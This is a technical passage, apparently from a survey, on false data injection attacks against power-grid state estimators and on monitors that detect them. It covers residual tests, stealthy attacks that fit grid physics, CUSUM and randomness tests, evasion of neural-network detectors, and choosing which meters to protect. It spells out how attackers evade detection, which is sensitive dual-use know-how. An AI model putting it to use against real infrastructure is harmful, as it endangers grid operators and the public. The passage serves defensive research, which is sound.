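An alarm does not always show which meter is wrong. With two meters, the residuals are always the same size, so they cannot identify the false reading. A third meter makes this possible if only one reading is false, but if two are false, the computer may remove the correct one. Suppose two meters read 13 and a third correctly reads 10. The estimate is 12, the residuals are 1, 1 and −2, and J is 600, far above the threshold. The correct meter has the largest residual, so the computer removes it. The new estimate is 13, and the two remaining readings agree perfectly. Power engineers call errors like these *interacting bad data*, and they knew long before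 anyone studied attacks that the largest-normalized-residual test handles them poorly. If the alarm clears after the computer removes a reading, the remaining readings may still be wrong.

Kekatos and colleagues call an attack *observable* if the resulting set of readings matches no possible state of the grid, so the operator can tell that something is wrong, and *identifiable* if the operator can also work out which readings are false. Let D be the smallest number of readings that differ between any two states of the grid, ignoring noise. Any attack on up to D − 1 readings is observable, but only attacks on up to (D − 1)/2 readings, rounded down, are sure to be identifiable. With three meters on one quantity, D is 3, so the operator can always detect two false readings but can be sure of locating only one.

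Some grids contain *critical* measurements, without which the computer cannot determine the state. No other reading can be used to check a critical one, so the estimate fits it even when it is false. In these grids D is 1, and one false critical reading is enough to mislead the operator without raising an alarm.

### False data that fit the grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter published the general result at a conference in 2009 and expanded it in their 2011 article. Suppose someone adds false data a to the readings, so that the control center receives z + a. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the estimate shifts by exactly c, and the residual stays the same:

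$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

In the two-meter example, H is a column of two ones and c is 3, so the attack vector a adds 3 to both readings. A false data injection of this kind is an *unobservable attack*, because the false readings fit a possible state of the grid.

The attack leaves every entry of the residual unchanged, so the largest-normalized-residual test fails in the same way as the chi-squared test, and so does any other test that uses only the residual. At any threshold, an alarm is exactly as likely with the attack as without it, so lowering the threshold produces more false alarms without helping to distinguish an attack from normal operation.

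False data that do not have this form consist of two parts, one that fits the grid and one that doesn't. Only the second part enters the residual. When one of the two meters reads 3 too high, the false data are (0, 3), which is the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). The first part shifts the estimate by 1.5 without changing the residual, and the second adds 450 to J on average. This is why the test works well against accidental errors. In the 300-bus system, the false data that leave the residual unchanged form a 300-dimensional subspace of a 1,122-dimensional space. A random error has practically no chance of falling entirely within that subspace, but someone who knows H can choose false data that lie in it.

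A more sophisticated calculation on the same set of readings would not help much, because the false readings are exactly what the meters would have shown, with the same measurement errors, if the true state had been x + c. A monitor can flag the readings only if other information makes x + c unlikely, for example that the grid was in a very different state a minute ago. Dynamic monitors and classifiers trained on past data use this kind of information.

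Power engineers already knew that the residual cannot reveal some errors. Liu, Ning and Reiter cite work from 1989 on undetected mistakes in the recorded layout of the grid. They added the attacker's point of view by asking how much someone could falsify deliberately, and with how few meters.

### How many meters are enough

An attacker can keep a whole grid's readings consistent without controlling most of its meters, because each voltage angle affects only the readings near its bus. To falsify one chosen state variable in the 300-bus system while keeping all the others correct, Liu, Ning and Reiter needed about 10 of the 1,122 meters in most cases and fewer than 40 in every case. When the other variables were allowed to change too, 27 meters were always enough.

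In all five test systems, which ranged from 9 to 300 buses, an attacker could falsify at least one state variable by compromising four meters. So a large grid is not safer merely because it has more meters. Extra readings help expose a false reading only if they depend on the same part of the grid as the false one.

These figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to falsify. An attacker limited to a random set needed between 30% and 70% of all meters to have a reasonable chance of success. With 30% of the meters, the chance of finding any unobservable attack was about 0.6 in the 300-bus system and 0.1 in the 118-bus system. Which meters the defender protects therefore matters more than how many. Engineers can rank meters by their *security index*, the smallest number of readings an attacker must falsify together to change that meter's reading without changing the residual.

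An attacker whose false data do not fit exactly can still hide some error in the gap between the normal residual and the threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter show that the largest error that can be hidden this way is proportional to how much of the gap the attacker uses. A tighter threshold therefore limits an attacker with an imperfect fit, but it also causes more false alarms and has no effect on an attacker with a perfect fit.

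In practice, an attacker also faces protected meters, experienced operators and a changing grid configuration that normally only the control center knows. Liu, Ning and Reiter add that the linear model becomes inaccurate in large power systems, so false data that fit the model may not fit the real grid.

Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested this last limit in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*. They ran real control-center software, with a nonlinear estimator and the largest-normalized-residual test, on a simulated network of 14 substations. They computed the false readings from a simplified linear model that ignored the grid's current operating state, and targeted the reported power flow on one line between two substations.

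When Teixeira, Dán and colleagues changed only the target reading, the software accepted an error of 20 megawatts but detected errors above 30 megawatts and removed the reading. When they changed seven readings at five substations to agree with each other, there was no residual alarm even at 150 megawatts, more than half of the line's nominal 260. The estimated flow was then 137.5 megawatts, while the true flow was about 15 megawatts in the opposite direction. At 200 megawatts, the estimator failed to find a solution, which operators would presumably notice. The linear approximation was evidently accurate enough to hide a very large error, at least on this network. They point out that their attacker had a detailed network model and access to several substations, and could probably have used these to do more harm.

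The attack did change the contingency analysis of possible outages, which gave 2 warnings before the attack, 10 at an error of 100 megawatts and 27 at 150. The warnings during the attack were based on a false grid state, and an operator who believed them might have taken harmful action. A sudden jump in warnings with no outage to explain it is also a good reason to check the data, but it is not a reliable signal, since a false state that looked safer than the real one would presumably have produced fewer warnings.

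### The limit in nonlinear models

Real power flows depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of their angles. The linear equation z = Hx + e therefore becomes z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear, and the algebra that makes the attack a = Hc undetectable no longer applies exactly. Xiao and Weng (2026) describe the nonlinear case geometrically in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*.

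If the meters had no errors, each possible state of the grid would produce one set of readings. These sets of readings form a surface in a space with one dimension per meter. The state estimator looks for the point on the surface closest to the actual readings, and J is the squared distance to that point, measured in units of normal meter error. The surface is flat in the linear model and curved in the nonlinear model, but in both cases the residual test raises an alarm if the readings are too far from it. If the readings move from one point on the surface to another, they pass the test, however far apart the two points are.

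This argument holds regardless of how the attacker arrived at the false readings or how much they knew about the grid. It also applies to some detectors that contain no physical model. A common type of machine-learning detector is trained to reproduce normal readings and flags any readings it reproduces badly. This is also a distance test, except that the detector has learned the surface from past data. If the learned surface is close to the real one, the two tests accept roughly the same readings.

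Xiao and Weng simulated six test grids with 14 to 200 buses, using real demand data from a utility in Pittsburgh and 2% measurement noise. They tried the chi-squared test and a learned detector at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. In every grid, both detectors flagged the false readings no more often than their false-alarm rates, so an alarm was not evidence of an attack.

The size of the falsification made some difference. The following figures are for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

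| Size of the falsification, relative to the standard one | Chi-squared test: alarms | Learned detector: alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 5.4% |

The learned detector did worse throughout, which Xiao and Weng attribute to its lack of an explicit physical model. Even at the largest size, the chi-squared test raised an alarm for only 7.6% of the false sets of readings, so a single alarm would make an attack about one and a half times as likely as before. Counting alarms would give an operator more information. If successive alarms are independent, about 700 estimates are enough to distinguish a rate of 7.6% from one of 5% fairly reliably. With an estimate every 10 to 30 seconds, that would take two to six hours. Counting would not help at the standard size, where there is no excess of alarms.

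The chi-squared test also caught more of the false readings when Xiao and Weng cut the attacker's past data from 1,440 sets of readings to 144. As they reduced the number of meters the attacker could falsify on the 14-bus grid, detection rose gradually at first, then sharply once the number fell below a critical level. A utility therefore has reason to protect its archived readings as well as its meters, especially since, as Xiao and Weng mention, outside companies now process much of this data.

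The researchers conclude that better detector design alone cannot overcome the limit. This is right for detectors that measure how far one set of readings is from the surface, but a better detector can still help if the false readings are near the surface but not on it. Two of the researchers' own later results are good evidence of this. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on the loops in a grid's layout. Voltage angle differences around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero, because the loop ends at the bus where it began. In the linear model, each difference is proportional to the flow on a line, so the flows around a loop must satisfy a fixed equation. The operator knows which lines form loops, and the detector estimates the rest of the equation from past readings, so it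 doesn't need precise data about the lines.

Li, Xiao and colleagues compared this loop check with the standard residual test and with a check that learned the equations from past readings alone. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Test grid | Standard residual test | Check learned from data alone | Loop check |
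|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 27.8 | 30.2 | 44.2 |
| 30 buses | 19.7 | 57.0 | 91.8 |
| 57 buses | 16.1 | 71.7 | 98.5 |
| 118 buses | 66.2 | 94.3 | 99.5 |

The loop check did much better than the other two checks on the two middle-sized grids. On the largest grid, the check that uses no knowledge of the layout did nearly as well, and on the smallest grid none of the three was good enough to use. Li, Xiao and colleagues suggest that attacks are easier to detect on larger grids because those grids have more loops. The 14-bus grid has 20 lines, so it has only seven independent loops. Local distribution networks often have no loops, so this detector would have nothing to check on them.

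These results are consistent with the general limit. The attacker in the experiment worked out the false readings from past data, and according to the paper, those readings fell outside the physically possible set. But readings of the form z + Hc satisfy every loop equation as well as the genuine readings do, so the loop check is in effect a more sensitive residual test that still cannot detect them.

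### Two different blind spots

Monitoring the task score would not reveal that the robots were speeding, because the score was accurate but did not include safety. A residual test can fail for a different reason. It detects only errors that conflict with physics, so it can miss an attack that replaces the readings it checks with false but physically consistent ones.

The residual test indicates only whether the state estimate is consistent enough to use, not whether the grid is safe. If a line is overloaded and every meter reports this correctly, the readings agree and the residual is normal. Control centers check for overloads separately, by comparing the estimated state with the grid's limits. If an unobservable attack makes an overloaded line appear lightly loaded, the residual stays normal and the limit check finds no overload on that line.

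A normal residual is still better evidence against an attack than a normal task score, because it is harder for an attacker to produce. The attacker must know the grid or have a lot of its past data, and must also control a suitable group of meters. A normal residual therefore rules out most accidental faults and many poorly equipped attackers. It is much weaker evidence of how wrong the estimate could be if the attacker does control the right meters. In the linear model, c can be arbitrarily large without changing J, and in the control-center experiment the size of the error was limited only by the point at which the software stopped finding a solution.

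The two monitors also need different repairs. An accurate measurement of safety cost would have exposed the speeding robots. Adding a residual test to such a vehicle, such as a comparison of wheel speed with satellite speed, would catch a false reading from one sensor but not matching false readings from both. It would also miss speeding when the sensors were accurate. For the grid, another calculation on the same readings cannot reveal the attack, and the monitor needs information that the attacker could not make consistent with the rest. In the example with three meters, the computer had the correct reading of 10 but discarded it because nothing identified that meter as more reliable than the other two.

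## Tests that use measurements over time or past data

Earlier readings can supply some of this information. Suppose two meters on a line both read 13 when the true flow is 10. If both read 10 one measurement earlier, and the flow cannot change by more than 0.5 between measurements, the new readings must be false even though they agree. A *static monitor*, such as the residual test, checks each set of readings alone and would miss the false readings. A *dynamic monitor* checks whether the readings over time fit how the system can change.

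A simple limit on the rate of change only slows an attack, because the readings could still drift from 10 to 13 over six measurements. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) cites a demonstration in which false GPS signals slowly took a yacht off its intended route. To detect slow drift, a monitor needs either a more complete model of how the system moves or a way to add up weak evidence over many readings.

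### Attacks that a dynamic monitor cannot detect

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, worked out exactly which attacks escape a dynamic monitor. Their grid model includes the generators' heavy rotors, which speed up or slow down when the mechanical power driving them differs from the electrical power they deliver. After some simplification, the model is

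$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu,\qquad y = Cx + Du$$

Here x contains the angle and speed of every rotor, ẋ is its rate of change, y is the list of readings, and u is the attack. The matrix A describes how the rotors influence each other through the lines, and C describes what the sensors measure. An attack can act on the grid through B or falsify readings through D.

Let y(x₀, u, t) be the readings at time t if the grid starts in state x₀ and is under attack u. An attack is *undetectable* if there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

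$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t)$$

at every time the monitor checks. In other words, the readings during the attack are the same as normal operation could have produced from some starting state. For a dynamic monitor, a single starting state must explain the whole record. For a static monitor, a different state can explain each set of readings, even if the grid could never have moved from one of these states to the next.

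A static monitor also cannot detect a purely physical attack, such as a change to a generator's power, because the readings are correct. A dynamic monitor may detect the attack because the rotors are changing speed for no known reason.

The main result is that a dynamic monitor misses an attack only if the attack excites nothing but the system's *zero dynamics*, which is internal motion that does not affect the output. For example, suppose a sensor measures the total water in two tanks. An attacker can empty one tank by pumping its water into the other, and the reading will not change no matter how long the monitor runs. A level gauge on either tank would detect the transfer.

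In the grid model, an undetectable attack exists if there are a number s, a nonzero state x and an attack g for which

$$sx = Ax + Bg,\qquad Cx + Dg = 0$$

The first equation means that the hidden motion follows the physics of the grid, and the second means that it adds nothing to the readings. The number s, which can be complex, determines how the motion develops. The motion grows if the real part of s is positive and dies away if it is negative.

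The choice of sensors can therefore matter more than the length of the record. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives an example with three generators and six buses. When the sensors measured only the angle and speed of the first generator, a physical attack at two buses could make the other two generators unstable while the first behaved normally. Replacing the speed sensor with a voltage-angle sensor at another bus removed this possibility, provided that the monitor knew the state of the grid when the attack began. Without that knowledge, some hidden motion was still possible, but all the values of s had negative real parts, so the motion would die out rather than build up into instability. The slowest such motion would halve about every 0.85 seconds.

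The monitor runs a simulation of the grid, continually corrects it with the readings, and raises an alarm if the simulation and readings differ. If the simulation starts from the true state, every detectable attack produces a difference. If it starts from a guess, it has an initial error that fades over time, and this error can mask only attacks that fade at least as fast.

Identifying which components are under attack is harder. The monitor can identify every possible set of k compromised components only if no set of up to 2k components allows an undetectable attack. The 2011 method also needs a separate simulation for each possible set. With 100 components, four of them compromised, it would need about 3.9 million.

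### Four false readings in a 14-bus grid

Pasqualetti and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitor on the standard 14-bus test grid. The sensors measured the power entering or leaving every bus, the flow on every line, and one angle, either a rotor angle or the voltage angle at a bus. The attacker could falsify every reading except the angle but could not alter the grid itself.

Four false readings are enough to evade a static monitor on this grid. The dynamic monitor detects every attack on the readings, however many the attacker falsifies, if it has one exact angle measurement. Both monitors receive this measurement, but a static monitor can infer little about the rest of the grid from one correct angle at a single moment. Over time, the movement of one rotor depends on all the others, so a dynamic monitor can use that movement to reconstruct the state of the whole grid and calculate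 what every other sensor should read.

Pasqualetti and colleagues acknowledge in their 2012 paper that this result requires an angle measurement known to be correct, for example because the operator has protected it with costly security equipment. An attacker who could also falsify the angle could imitate a different but entirely normal history of the grid.

The proof also assumes that the grid is linear, the readings are continuous and free of noise, and the monitor knows the model exactly. Noise can only make detection harder, because any attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and an attacker can also hide small changes that look like noise. In a real grid, the effect of a distant generator on one rotor may be too small to separate from measurement error.

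A less obvious assumption is that the monitor knows about every normal change in generation and demand. In the model, an unexplained change in demand is mathematically the same as a physical attack, and the 14-bus result excludes physical attacks. Customers switch equipment on and off without telling the control center. A practical monitor must allow for such changes, so an attacker can pass off some false readings as changes in demand.

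Control centers also collect readings too rarely to follow much of the rotors' motion. Pasqualetti and colleagues say that limited communication and poor dynamic models kept operators using static methods for many years. They expect both obstacles to disappear with newer technology such as phasor measurement units, sensors that take frequent, precisely timed measurements of voltage angles.

### Adding up small deviations

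A monitor that allows for noise has to tolerate some difference between the predicted and actual readings. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, studied how much an attacker can do within that tolerance. Their monitor uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next readings from earlier readings and commands. The residual is now the gap between the actual readings and this prediction. At each step k, the monitor combines the residuals r of all m sensors into one number:

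$$z_k = r_k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r_k$$

The matrix Σ holds the residuals' normal variances and covariances. In normal operation, z averages m, the number of sensors.

The chi-squared test raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. Murguia and Ruths call it static because it judges each value of z separately, although the predictions already depend on earlier readings. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S:

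$$S_k = \max(0,\ S_{k-1} + z_k - b)$$

At each step, the monitor adds z to a running total and subtracts a fixed amount b, but never lets the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ, then resets the total to zero. b has to be larger than m, or the total would grow without limit in normal operation. Setting b just above m makes the test most sensitive to small changes.

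With one sensor, a chi-squared threshold of 6.63 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an attacker holds z at 6, the chi-squared test never raises an alarm, even though z normally averages 1. A CUSUM with b = 2 and τ = 10 adds 4 at each step, so it reaches 12 and raises an alarm at the third step. After a single value of 6, normal values would soon bring the total back down. A test of this kind caught the false pump reports in the water-treatment plant.

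An attacker who knows about the CUSUM can still stay below its threshold. Murguia and Ruths assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls all the sensors, reads them live, and knows the model, the filter and the test. Against the chi-squared test, the attacker can keep z at α forever. Against the CUSUM, the attacker can raise z higher once at the start, but after that a constant z can be at most b. The attacker must also know the running total when the attack begins. The monitor never sends this number over the network, so the attacker needs a complete record of past readings to work it out.

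The controller acts on the filter's estimate, so an error in the estimate can push the real process off course. The bound on the long-run error is larger under the chi-squared test by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\alpha/b}$$

Murguia and Ruths state that, at false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%, the chi-squared test allows at least twice the error bound of the CUSUM. Their formula for this factor, √(α/b), gives a lower value at the upper end of the range. With two sensors and b close to 2, α is 9.21 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 4.60 at 10%, so the factor falls from about 2.1 to 1.5. The stated figure seems to leave out the square root. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, with three sensors, a false-alarm rate of 2% and a more cautious b of 6, the factor was 1.28.

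A monitor can get most of the same benefit by adding up z over a fixed number of recent steps. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) calculates thresholds for a reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column below follows from these thresholds, assuming the attack has a constant size.

| Test | Largest constant z without an alarm | Error bound relative to CUSUM |
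|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, one step | 7.81 | 1.61 |
| Sum over 4 steps | 5.26 | 1.32 |
| Sum over 50 steps | 3.59 | 1.09 |
| CUSUM, with b at its theoretical minimum | 3.00 | 1 |

The average of many normal values of z varies less than a single value, so the threshold per step can be closer to the normal average of 3. But a longer window takes longer to fill with suspicious readings, so the monitor may react more slowly to a sudden attack.

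These limits apply only to processes that are stable without control, such as the reactor. If a process is unstable, like a pole balanced on end, even a small hidden error can grow without limit under either test. The limits also assume that the attacker never causes an alarm. Tunga and colleagues warn that an attacker who causes alarms at the normal false-alarm rate can do arbitrarily large damage unless the monitor runs further tests, because neither test limits how large z can be when an alarm occurs.

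### Whether residuals still look random

Without an attack, residuals are positive about as often as negative, and their signs and sizes vary in no particular order. An attacker who wants to push a vehicle to the left has to falsify the readings mostly in one direction, which may disturb this randomness even if every residual is small. Bonczek and colleagues therefore added two randomness tests to the usual tests of residual size.

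The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether residuals are symmetric around zero. The monitor ranks recent residuals from smallest to largest by absolute value, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. For the residuals 0.2, −0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and −1.1, the positive residuals have ranks 1, 3 and 4, which total 8, and the negative residuals have ranks 2 and 5, which total 7. The totals are nearly equal, as expected when residuals are symmetric. If all five residuals were positive, the totals would be 15 and 0. A real test uses at least 20 residuals.

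The serial independence runs test checks whether the order of the residuals looks random. The monitor counts how often the residuals switch between rising and falling. A window of 100 random residuals should have about 66 separate rises and falls. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than 58 or more than 73 would raise an alarm. Too many can be as suspicious as too few, because values that alternate perfectly are not random either.

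Bonczek and colleagues tried both tests on the speed sensor of a simulated ground vehicle. One attack shifted the average residual while reducing its spread, and the other created a repeating pattern of rises and falls. The researchers chose both attacks so that they would not trigger more alarms from the residual test or the CUSUM. These are the alarm rates when every test had a target false-alarm rate of 5%:

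| Situation | Symmetry test | Order test | Residual test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Shifted average | 99.8% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Repeating pattern | 3.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Each randomness test detected one of the attacks almost every time but did not detect the other. Both randomness tests missed a third attack, which the CUSUM detected. The researchers also falsified the heading sensor of a small physical vehicle. The vehicle drove into a restricted area while the residual test showed nothing unusual, but the alarm rate of the matching randomness test rose.

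The high detection rates are for attacks that ignored the randomness tests, so they say little about an attacker who knows about them. For that case, Bonczek and colleagues calculated how often an attacker can push a residual all the way to the threshold in one direction. Without the symmetry test, the answer is every time. With it, the share approaches 29.3% as the window gets longer:

$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.293$$

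The residuals at the threshold are the largest, so they rank highest, and balancing them takes many small residuals of the opposite sign. For a window of 100 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same calculation gives 37%, because the test must allow more imbalance in a shorter window. The test therefore cuts the largest steady push by about two thirds but does not eliminate it.

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Four tests with a false-alarm rate of 5% each could together raise a false alarm in up to 20% of decisions, and testing several sensors on a vehicle can increase that further. Bonczek and colleagues consider a sensor compromised only if its recent alarm rate exceeds a chosen level.

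*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a simpler version that does not need to store past residuals. The monitor keeps a running count of whether z is above or below a reference value, such as its median, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a set limit. With a limit of 3, alarms occur in each direction about once every 12 readings in normal operation, so the sign of a possible attack is a change in the alarm rate.

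None of these tests can detect an attack that excites only the zero dynamics. The readings during such an attack, including their noise, are exactly what the system could have produced in normal operation, so the residuals have normal sizes, signs and order.

### Detectors trained on past data

A grid state can be physically possible but very unusual. For example, false readings may imply that demand has fallen sharply at three buses and risen at a fourth on an ordinary weekday afternoon. The residual test would accept these readings if they were consistent, but a detector trained on past data to recognize normal states might reject them.

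Many such detectors use past data only in training and judge one set of readings at a time. By the definition above, these are static monitors, but they have extra information about which states are likely.

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, trace this approach to a 2016 study that applied several standard machine-learning methods. Researchers began using deep neural networks in 2017. Later versions needed fewer labeled examples of attacks, or none, and some could also indicate which readings were false. By 2021, other researchers had shown how to create false readings that pass both the residual test and a neural network.

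Xiao and Weng's detector was trained only on normal readings, whereas Chen and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 normal sets of readings and 5,000 simulated attacks, all of which fitted the equations of the grid. In the normal data, demand at each bus varied by up to 20% and the generators ran at the lowest-cost settings for that demand. The attacks changed the state at random, so the resulting combinations of supply and demand would rarely have been the cheapest, which is probably part of what the networks learned to recognize. An attacker who chose a more typical state would presumably be harder to detect.

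High accuracy on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on standard grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. The ranges below cover all three grids.

| Detector | Accuracy on normal readings and ordinary attacks | Detection of attacks designed to evade a network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed networks with four different defenses | 89.5–98.9% | 0% |
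| Network with randomly changed parameters | 96.8–97.8% | 79.8–91.8% |
| Earlier method with several networks | Over 99% | 72.3–91.5% |
| Changing pool of networks and physical changes to the grid | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Two of the fixed networks had been trained on attacks designed to evade them. One of these was 98.9% accurate on ordinary data from the 14-bus grid but detected none of the new attacks. The attacker could test each set of false readings against the current network and adjust the readings until the network accepted them, which made a detection rate of zero almost inevitable.

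### A changing pool of networks

Chen and colleagues propose replacing a single fixed network with a changing pool of ten. They make ten copies of one network, change each copy's parameters at random by up to 10%, and retrain the copies on different simulated attacks. Some copies also train on attacks designed to evade a network. The ten networks vote on each set of readings, and the operator regularly replaces the whole pool. False readings that evade one network often fail to evade another, so it is harder to evade the majority.

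The pool detected 94.2% of evasive attacks on the 14-bus grid when six of its ten networks were trained on such attacks. Training more than six this way improved detection only slightly. When the researchers also physically changed the grid's lines, detection rose above 99% with only one network trained on evasive attacks.

Although Chen and colleagues call these figures detection accuracy, they are the share of attacks detected and do not include false alarms.

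The comparison with the fixed networks also gives the pool an advantage. The attacker facing a fixed network knew its current settings, while the evasive attacks on the pool were designed against the original network that the researchers had copied to make the pool. The 94.2% therefore measures how well the pool detects an attacker whose knowledge is out of date. It does not show how the pool would perform if the attacker obtained the ten networks in use, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such pools have weaknesses. The argument for the defense depends on replacing the pool before an attacker can learn it.

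Computing time limits how often the operator can do this. Training the pool took just over an hour for the 14-bus grid. According to the researchers' timings, the same pool would take about two hours for the 118-bus grid with the linear model and nearly three with the nonlinear one. They estimate that changing the grid's physical settings every few hours is frequent enough, and the operator can train the next pool in advance.

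A learned detector can limit an attack even when the attacker evades it. Chen and colleagues found that larger falsifications had to be changed more to evade the original network, and these changes tended to make them smaller. The pool was also more likely to detect larger falsifications. A detection rate of zero does not measure how much of the intended effect the attacker gave up to stay hidden.

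### When the grid changes

A learned detector can go out of date without any attack. If a line goes out of service, power takes other routes, and normal readings may no longer resemble the training data. New power plants and changes in customers' habits could have the same effect more gradually. The residual test also has to be updated after a line outage, but it needs only the new grid layout, while a learned detector needs new examples and more training. Simulated demand in the 2025 experiments varied within the same range throughout, so the results do not show how quickly a detector would go out of date in a real grid.

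Chen and colleagues shorten retraining with meta-learning, which prepares a network in advance to adapt to new configurations from a few examples. Adapting one network to a changed 14-bus grid took 19 seconds. This works best for planned changes, since the operator can have the new detector ready beforehand. After an unexpected outage, the old detector would be least reliable when operators most need a correct picture of the grid. Operators already check the consequences of the most likely outages, and they could also prepare a detector for each one. At 19 seconds each, preparing for the loss of any one of the 14-bus grid's 20 lines would take a little over six minutes, but a large grid has many more lines, and several can fail at once.

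## Protected sensors and direct measurement of safety

Residual tests and learned detectors both rely on readings that an attacker may have altered. The simplest remedy is to secure some of the meters and their links to the control center, then check all other readings against theirs. The dynamic monitor of Pasqualetti and colleagues needed only one secure angle measurement on the 14-bus grid, but it also needed an exact model of the grid's dynamics. A static monitor works without that model but requires many more secure meters.

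### How many readings to protect

In the linear model, false data escape the residual test if they have the form a = Hc, where c is the resulting shift in the estimated state. An attacker who cannot change the protected readings has to choose c so that those entries of a are zero:

$$H_P\,c = 0$$

H_P consists of the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. If the protected readings alone determine the state of the grid, the only solution to H_P c = 0 is c = 0, which means no attack. Otherwise, a nonzero c also satisfies the equation, and an attacker who controls the remaining meters can shift the estimate without changing the residual. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a set of readings that determines the state is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks.

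A grid with N buses has N − 1 unknown voltage angles, because one bus is the reference. The operator therefore needs N − 1 protected readings, however many meters the grid has. When two meters measure the same flow, there is only one unknown, so protecting one meter is enough to expose a false reading from the other.

The estimation software also has to treat protected readings differently. Otherwise it may discard a correct reading because two false ones contradict it, as in the earlier three-meter example. Software that never discards a protected reading would remove the two false ones instead, but an attacker can still hide errors about as small as normal meter noise.

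In *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018) expect the cost of protecting N − 1 readings to exceed any practical security budget on a grid with several thousand buses. They worked out what protecting fewer readings can achieve on a 14-bus grid with 17 measurements.

Their method uses *critical sets*. Losing all the readings in a critical set would leave part of the grid's state undetermined, but restoring any one of them would determine it again. The other readings place no constraint on that part of the state, so an attacker who controls the whole set can falsify it without making the readings inconsistent. Protecting one reading in the set prevents this.

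The smallest critical sets in this grid are three pairs of readings. By protecting one reading from each pair, the operator stops every unobservable attack on fewer than three readings. The rule requires a different protected reading for each pair, even though two of the pairs share a reading. If the operator protected only the shared reading for those two pairs, an attacker could falsify its two partners together.

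Stopping attacks of every size requires protecting at least 13 of the 17 readings. An operator who protects only three is assuming that no attacker controls a suitable group of three or more of the other readings. The calculation needs only a grid diagram and the meter positions, so it is easy to repeat when the configuration changes.

### Choosing meters with the security index

To choose which meters to protect, an operator can use the *security index*, the fewest readings that must be false together to hide a change in a given one. Sou, Sandberg and Johansson (2012), in *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem*, write it, in the notation used here, as

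$$\alpha_k=\min_{c}\ \lVert Hc\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_k c=1,\quad H_P c=0$$

Here ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, and H_k is the row of H for reading k. The condition H_k c = 1 means that reading k changes. The value 1 is arbitrary, because scaling c does not change the count. Every protected reading adds a condition, so protection can raise the index but never lower it. If no solution remains, the index is infinite. For two meters on the same flow, each reading has an index of 2, and protecting one makes the other's index infinite.

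A low index marks a weak point. The index is hard to calculate exactly for large grids, though Sou and colleagues found an efficient exact method for grids that meter only line flows. Some approximate methods can miss the smallest set of readings, which makes a meter look safer than it is.

In *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, Dán and Sandberg (2010) used the index to decide how to spend a limited budget for protecting meters. They simulated a 14-bus grid with 54 meters and a 118-bus grid with 490, more than grids of these sizes normally have. Most readings had an index of 7, and the lowest on the 14-bus grid was 4. Protecting a single meter seldom helped much, because it raised the lowest index only if that meter was one of the four involved in the easiest attack.

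Dán and Sandberg then compared two rules for adding protected meters one at a time. Choosing the meter that appears most often in the easiest attacks raised the lowest index faster. Choosing the meter that appears in the largest number of minimal attacks across all readings raised the average index more, but left the lowest index unchanged for the first eight meters. On the 14-bus grid, both rules reached complete protection with 13 meters, the theoretical minimum, so an operator could add protection gradually there without needing extra meters.

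All the readings from a substation often travel over one link. An attacker who takes over that link can falsify them all, but the operator can also secure them all at once. Complete protection required securing four substations on the 14-bus grid and 34 on the 118-bus grid. Partial protection helped less than it did when meters were secured individually. On the larger grid, an attacker still needed to compromise only a few substations until protection was almost complete.

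For complete protection, every substation must be protected or be next to one that is, but this is not always enough. Another choice of four substations to protect on the 14-bus grid met this condition but still allowed an attack. Power readings give only the differences in voltage angle between neighboring buses, and the areas these four substations covered did not overlap, so no protected reading fixed the angles in one area relative to those in another.

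A minimal set of protected meters also has no redundancy. *Managing False Data Injection Attacks During Contingency of Secured Meters*, a 2019 article, proves that if the operator chooses the N − 1 meters in such a set badly, losing protection at just one of them can allow the most serious kind of attack.

### Phasor measurement units

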